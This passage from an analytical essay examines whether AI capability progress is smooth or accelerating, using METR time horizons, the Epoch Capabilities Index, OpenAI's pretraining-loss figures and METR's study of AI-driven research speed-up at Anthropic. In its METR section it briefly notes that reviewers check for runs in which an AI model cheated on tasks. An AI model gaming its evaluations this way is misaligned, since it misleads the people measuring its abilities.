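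These results are compatible. The contest starts with a Transformer and keeps the model small, so it leaves out both the biggest design change and the gains that appear only at scale. Researchers make many small improvements within an established design, as Hanson would expect, but the switch to that design was a much larger step.

### From small models to large ones

Gundlach and colleagues trained networks with fewer than 30 million weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that an early version of their paper extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute. Over that range, a slight error in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the estimated gain.

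Small experiments can also miss an important discovery or exaggerate a minor one. Chinchilla's balance of weights and text saves little compute at the scale of the original experiments, but reduces the compute needed several-fold at the scale of later models. Some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. Filtering out poor text could do the reverse, as Forethought cites research in which its benefit shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han give the plausible explanation that large networks have much more room for poor text than small ones. They add that better model designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a comparison at 10^19 FLOP can't measure.

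Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of small models with different random seeds, but nobody can afford to do that with a leading model. So when a new ability appears in a single large model, outsiders can't tell whether every model of that size would have it.

Reinforcement learning is harder still to study at small scale, because it can reward only successes that the model already sometimes achieves. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 0.6 percent chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem once in 100 attempts, the chance is 47 percent. A modest gain from pretraining could therefore make reinforcement learning work well on a problem where it had been useless. Forethought considers it likely that reinforcement learning becomes more effective with scale, but no experiment has yet produced a clean curve of its benefit against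 compute.

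## Trends across released models

Outsiders can't train hundreds of copies of a leading model, but they can test each model a company releases and plot its score against its release date. The resulting trend combines the effects of everything that changed between models, including compute, data, training methods and the effort developers put into particular tests. But it covers the systems that people disagree about. Most of the argument concerns two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

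### From task times to a trend

METR gets most of its human times from contractors. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the AI models, and METR averages their successful times. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have about five years' experience on average. Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

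P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon.

A model's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

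*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

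Recent models have improved faster than the original trend. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), put the doubling time at about 210 days historically (3.3-fold growth a year), 185 days in 2024 (3.9-fold) and 135 days in 2025 (6.5-fold). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months (eightfold growth a year) for the plot that METR replaced in November 2026.

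Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. Companies did greatly expand reinforcement learning, and several trained models with much more compute than GPT-4 used. But GPT-5 fell far short of eight hours, and he saw no very large jumps.

The doubling time is a firmer result than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when he took failed human attempts into account. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling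 time, but one that grows with task length does. METR may have introduced such an error, for example, by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check this.

### Joining benchmarks together

Most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so none of them covers the whole history of language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind ECI. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness at the same time. Models that took both an easy benchmark and a harder one make it possible to place the two on the same scale.

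The scale's zero point is the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. (ECI uses the same method with different units.) The scores of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year. The method does not force progress to look steady, because it uses neither release dates nor compute.

The scores also predict METR's horizons fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula

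horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58),

where *C* is a model's capability. It gives GPT-5 about 181 minutes, while METR measured 137. A straight line on one measure is therefore an exponential curve on the other.

Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in the trend in April 2024, when the slope nearly doubled, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. By the formula above, horizons would have doubled every 6.4 months before the breakpoint and every 3.3 months after it. The method was built partly to detect the acceleration that might follow if AI took over AI research, but one can't tell from a breakpoint alone what caused it.

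### Eight candidate curves

A curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit better to the data it is fitted on. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted other data. It tried eight types of curve on each of four measures: ECI; the logarithm of METR's horizon; an index built from several mathematics benchmarks; and one built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

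| Curve | Score at time *t* | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *a* + *bt* | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A possible jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | A slope that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | A slope that rises steadily |
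| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | A slope that keeps rising |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | A slope that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | An infinite score at time *t*₀ |

For ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. They then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this for each remaining model. Their main test was the average error over the six months after each fit. They also prepared the data in four ways, because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster. The main results were the same each time.

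Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump above the earlier trend, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

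The researchers chose their eight curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had appeared in 2024. Nobody fitting curves in June 2024 would have known to draw a separate line for those models, and later data can't fix this weakness in the test. The result is good evidence that the split describes what happened, but weaker evidence that this kind of curve-fitting can forecast the next change.

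WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. But the data include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so they could be too limited to show a real change in slope.

### Growth that levels off

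None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on November 19, 2025. The fitted curve rises ever faster until its inflection point, on June 6, 2025, and ever more slowly after that.

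METR had already considered S-curves and rejected them. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The fit also depends on how errors are measured. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fit their S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself. Under their method, an error of 5 minutes on a 5-minute horizon adds only 25 to the total, but a 10 percent error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188. The last few models therefore largely determine the shape of their curve.

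Ge and colleagues also fitted a more interesting model, in which two technologies multiply each other:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning).

One paper models base ability and reasoning as separate S-curves, with inflection points on November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. It proves that when several S-curves with staggered starts are multiplied together, the product keeps growing rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. On this view, larger models and more data drove progress until reasoning took over, and growth will stop unless a third breakthrough of similar size arrives. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens.

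The simple S-curve stopped fitting new models almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's inflection point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling is below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR first estimated its horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes.

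The two-part model has done badly too, though the evidence is less direct. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon with a seven-month doubling time gives only about four hours by February 2026, so METR's long-run trend was already too low before the two forecasts were due to separate. Progress continued after July. No model released between early June and early August beat Claude Fable 5's ECI score of 162, which might have looked like the start of a plateau. But in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

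Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was plausible, and they did not offer their model as a firm forecast. They acknowledged that they had judged their curves on the same data they used to fit them. The forecast also applies only if no new breakthrough arrives. A defender could say that one arrived in 2026, and continued growth can't refute the model unless someone defines a breakthrough beforehand. Extrapolating METR's trend has the opposite problem, because it means assuming that whatever produced past breakthroughs will keep producing them.

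### What a step on the scale means

A more basic objection is that nobody knows how to measure capability in equal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts AI benchmarks with the Celsius scale. One degree is the same difference in heat anywhere on that scale, but a one-point gain on a benchmark might be trivial or huge. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Lewis concludes that questions such as whether AI is improving exponentially, or whether a particular model was a big leap, have no good answer.

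Stretching the vertical axis can turn any rising curve into a straight line. Ho and colleagues' formula is an example, since the same progress is linear in their units and exponential in hours. Time horizons use a real unit, but an hour of human work does not always represent the same difficulty for an AI model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If so, models that kept doubling their horizons at the same rate after passing 30 minutes were improving faster than before.

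A single score also hides differences between skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on a mathematics version of ECI but 164 on a software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A model's overall score can also change over time. Epoch AI first gave Astra 166 and by November listed it at 169. In between, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new way of calculating the index, mainly to give better margins of error. The new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

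Some comparisons between models don't depend on the choice of scale. Stretching the scale can't change which of two models is better or when each came out, so it also can't change how long an old type of model takes to match the first of a new type.

### Easily checked tasks and tests that are too easy

Both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work harder to check.

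Models do much worse when people judge their work than when automatic tests do. One of METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and found that the models could not yet do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

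But these results measure how good the models are, not how fast they are improving. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons varied widely in length. A bias toward checkable tasks therefore seems to exaggerate models' ability more than their rate of progress, though results on WeirdML suggest it may affect the rate too.

Another problem is that the tests have become too easy for some models. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The chart that many people check for signs of a jump had therefore become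 least accurate for the most capable models.

In November, METR replaced the tests with a set that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

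### Horizons inside companies

OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the horizons their models reach in the companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) compared these with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. He converted each model's ECI score into a METR horizon at 80 percent success. The converted figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

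Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap means only that real work lags benchmarks by about 20 months. A widening gap would mean that AI is also improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. So far, the evidence that the gap is widening is a few months of data, mostly from one company.

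Part of the gap probably comes from the conversion. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 80 percent success was 63 minutes. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 3.4 hours by September 1, which is roughly 17 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated well beyond the horizons researchers used to work out how the two measures are related.

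Naam's critics also pointed to impossible tasks, which greatly shorten an 80 percent horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon was 14.5 hours at 50 percent success and 63 minutes at 80 percent, a 14-fold difference. If 15 percent of real requests were impossible, perhaps because a necessary file was missing, the model would have to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. By METR's formula, it could do that only on tasks shorter than five minutes, so its 80 percent horizon would fall another 14-fold with no change in its skill.

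Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job a company can hand over to an AI model. METR agrees, since its tasks are tidier than most paid work and its times are based on people new to the project. Naam's comparison is less useful for judging whether progress has been smooth. It includes little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, and it covers too short a period to show a jump or a change of slope.

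### A small jump and a steeper slope

Released models show a small jump in 2024 and a lasting increase in the rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models starts about 5 points above the line for other models, which is about ten months of progress at the old rate.

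The jump can also be measured without the scale, by how long models without reasoning took to catch up. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models, scored 136.6, and no model without reasoning beat it until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. By either method, the jump equaled less than a year of progress, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

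These lines may also explain why Ho and colleagues' breakpoint came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The steeper line, extended backwards, meets the other one early in 2024. A line with a single bend and no gap can't show a jump, so it has to bend early to reach the later scores. Models without reasoning may also have started improving faster. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, but by 10 points over the next 11 months. GPT-4's score in 2023 is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the slow first year may be partly measurement error.

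The steady rise since 2024 hides differences between companies. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 change was specific to OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. Epoch AI's table supports this, with Anthropic's best score rising by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026.

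EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes a similar change in Anthropic's internal index, and METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains much of it. Nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, two companies made the same change at different times, and the field as a whole did not accelerate twice. However, Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, so this explanation works only if the later increase in scale mattered more than the introduction of reasoning.

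Claude Fable 5.2 could be the start of another change in the trend. Extending the line for reasoning models to November 2026 gives a score of about 168. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is about five months ahead of the line. But Astra's score changed by half the difference between those two numbers after it was first published, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is only one data point.

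Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss bent much more sharply in early 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's capability index, MCI, shows a comparable break. METR researchers suggest in a December research note, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that models may differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. If so, a large improvement in pretraining could take time to appear in public scores.

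## Loss curves and research speed inside AI companies

AI companies rarely publish their models' pretraining losses, because the figures help competitors see how far along a company is. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, the oldest being GPT-3.5, and on December 4 Anthropic published its own loss curve. METR had also just published a study of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. These data measure the process Good and Yudkowsky were arguing about more directly than any public benchmark does, but outsiders can check much less of them.

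### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki published the figures to argue that companies should compare their models by log-perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. The levels in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third column converts each level into the probability the model typically gives the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
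|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", still to come |

The differences look small partly because much of any program is easy to predict. If four in five tokens were so obvious that they added nothing to the loss, the remaining fifth would have an average loss of 4.55 for GPT-4 and 3.8 for the model with an overall loss of 0.76. On those hard tokens, the later model would give the right answer about twice as much probability as GPT-4 does.

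Cotra and Denain fitted the figures, excluding an unreleased internal model, with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After it, log-perplexity fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The first line is flat because OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

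AI Impacts' method gives the size of the change. In the nine months from February to November, the new rate produces a fall of

0.156 × 0.75 = 0.117,

which at the old rate would have taken

0.117 / 0.022 ≈ 5.3 years.

Subtracting the nine months that passed leaves loss about 4.6 years ahead of its old trend. That is less than half the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. The gain also came from several successive models, so the curve has a sharp bend rather than a single jump. If the new rate continued, loss would be ten years ahead of the old trend by about October 2027.

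Even a straight-line fall in loss would have been faster than the scaling law predicts. When compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible part of the loss should shrink by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall should be a little smaller than the last.

Yudkowsky responded to the chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, the complaint he has always made about smooth curves. Pachocki partly answers it by naming a level beforehand, since he expects "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months at the 2026 rate, or around three years at the old rate. But "transformative capabilities" could mean almost anything, and a prediction that doesn't specify which abilities to expect is of limited use to someone preparing for them.

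### Why the curve bent

The most ordinary explanation is a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything its researchers had learned, and then used spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders estimate that a very large run takes three or four months, and GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which left enough time for such a run.

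This would be a mild case of a hardware overhang. OpenAI also had a good reason to delay pretraining. Transformer reports that, for a while, companies could get comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost by training existing models to reason.

The average over the whole period supports gw. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a log-perplexity of 0.91. If OpenAI reached 0.76 in autumn 2026, about three and a half years later, loss fell by an average of 0.043 a year, only twice the slope of METR's first line. Much of the sevenfold contrast comes from splitting the period into one part when pretraining had stalled and another when it was catching up.

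The scaling law allows a rough check on whether the total fall is surprising. The compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 with an unchanged method grows by a factor of

((0.91 − *E*) / (0.76 − *E*))^(1/*α*),

where *E* is the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code, which outsiders don't know. If *E* is 0.5, the factor is about 20 with Chinchilla's exponent and about 130 with the one Gundlach and colleagues found. Effective compute in the field has grown about 10.7-fold a year, so this is between one and a quarter and two years of normal growth. If *E* is 0.6, it is between two and three years. Either way, the fall took longer than normal growth would have needed. On these assumptions, the slow progress before 2026 needs more explaining than the fast progress since.

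The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. The test text is OpenAI's own code, and recent models have trained on more code than older ones, so they might have improved at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring some future gains.

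Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against Ord. He measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 openly released reasoning models on code, web text and a mix of other material. The three results were strongly correlated, and his conclusions about capability were much the same whichever he used. But other developers made these models, and OpenAI may have changed its training text more sharply than they did.

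A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also create an artefact. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o in 2024. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its models from 2024 onwards would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were. The first line would then be too flat and the sevenfold figure too high. The switch can't explain a bend in 2026, though, because it happened two years earlier.

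OpenAI also acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test text. This is a less serious problem because every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually difficult file raises all the scores and has less effect on the differences between them.

The remaining explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up research on pretraining. This fits the later part of the decline better than the start. Since a large run takes months, OpenAI's staff must have done most of the research behind a model from February or March 2026 during 2025, when AI agents were much weaker.

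More data could separate these explanations. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the new models fell on the old curve, OpenAI's progress would be due to more compute. If they fell below it, the progress would be due to better methods or data. If the backlog explanation is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has used up its stored research and spare computing power. If AI is doing more and more of the work, the fall could continue or become steeper.

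### Progress that loss does not measure

Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out much of what made models more capable after 2023. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their ECI capability scores were 127 and 149. Models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year, so the 22-point difference equals more than three and a half years of progress at that rate. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

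Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), makes the same general point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. If companies agreed not to go below a certain loss, they would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and they could use the time to look for better training methods. Anthropic's loss has fallen too, though its level isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

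Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on loss would miss. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's perplexity and its release date. Between January 2025 and July 2026, ECI scores rose 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity and 13.3 points a year among the best open models. This implies that 52 percent of the progress came from something other than better text prediction, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on loss could at most halve the rate of progress.

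The two measures therefore show breaks at different times, ECI in 2024 and loss in 2026. METR's explanation for the mismatch is still a hypothesis, and Techkoll notes that it comes from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

### METR's study at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed of research more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

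METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) described this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear account of how the two differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's includes more programming and more multi-step tasks that a model does by itself. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After one year, that put Anthropic about 0.9 years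 ahead of its old trend. By AI Impacts' standards this is a very small departure, but it would grow each year the new rate lasted.

Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

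Part of the change may also have been a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. METR had shown that a single jump does not explain the data, but dprkay found that a jump at the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits them quite well. Mythos models are larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, so some of the gain could have come from size. The chart has too few models to show whether there was a jump with a moderate acceleration or a larger acceleration with no jump.

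Anthropic's figures are close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, although it thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

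The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. All of these estimates rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker support than if they came from separate sources.

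### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but said this was substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old rate, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thought other causes had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but its 80 percent estimate refers to what was sustaining the higher speed a year later.

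Readers can't check this figure and have to rely on METR's judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also cautioned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

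The public evidence about individual researchers is only suggestive, because it measures how much faster they work and not how much faster the company's models improve. Anthropic reported in July that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued from this that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic staff have informally put the current gain at about 12-fold. Researchers who work several times faster still have to wait for experiments to run, so the pace at which the company's models improve rises by a much smaller factor. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, used a model of the kind covered in the next section to calculate that the two figures are roughly consistent.

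nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning would explain the change without AI-assisted research. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar break in 2024, since the agents of that time were too weak. nostalgebraist adds that if the field had really sped up twofold on two separate occasions, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. They aren't. Each company doubled its speed once, and whichever had done so most recently took the lead.

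This objection is strong against treating the AECI chart as sufficient evidence, but weaker against METR's full conclusion. METR already allows for other causes in late 2025, and it based its 80 percent partly on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. OpenAI's researchers have also had capable coding agents, so if agents speed up research, OpenAI's progress should have accelerated a second time. Its loss curve did bend in 2026, but gw's backlog explains that at least as well. Together, the two objections can explain both companies' data without assuming that AI sped up research. But they require a different cause for each company, which will be harder to believe if the bend in OpenAI's curve outlasts its backlog.

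According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent AI research from accelerating further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a twofold speed-up already rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold AI research back, but he still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. He finds the evidence strong that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate that progress would then keep accelerating.

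So far, research at Anthropic looks more like Christiano's gradual takeover by AI than like a nuclear pile crossing its threshold, because AI seems to have made a substantial difference while people were still doing an important part of the work. Yudkowsky could answer that he expected a mediocre stage and that it might be short.

### The surge in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of AI's output increasing abruptly. In May 2026, a single result, OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, made news. On October 6, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according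 to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

Almost none of this was visible in the summer, and two studies from those months gave little warning of what happened in October. In August, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of slope in public records of discoveries. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, though mathematics was harder to measure objectively. Discoveries of optimisations, such as faster algorithms, showed no dramatic acceleration. In June, Brand (2026) had checked academic papers for *Where is the acceleration of science?* and found no increase in the number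 of figures, tables or theorems per paper. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

However, the number of problems a model solves can rise greatly without a large increase in its ability. Suppose a model tries 4,000 equally difficult problems, and its chance of solving each one follows the benchmark formula from the first section, with a steepness of 1. If its capability is 6 units below their difficulty, it solves about 10. At 4 units below, it solves about 72, and at 2 units below, about 477. Each 2-unit gain in capability multiplies the number solved by about seven. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would make the rise more gradual, but a model far below the level of most open problems can still go from solving almost none to solving hundreds without any sudden change in how fast it improves.

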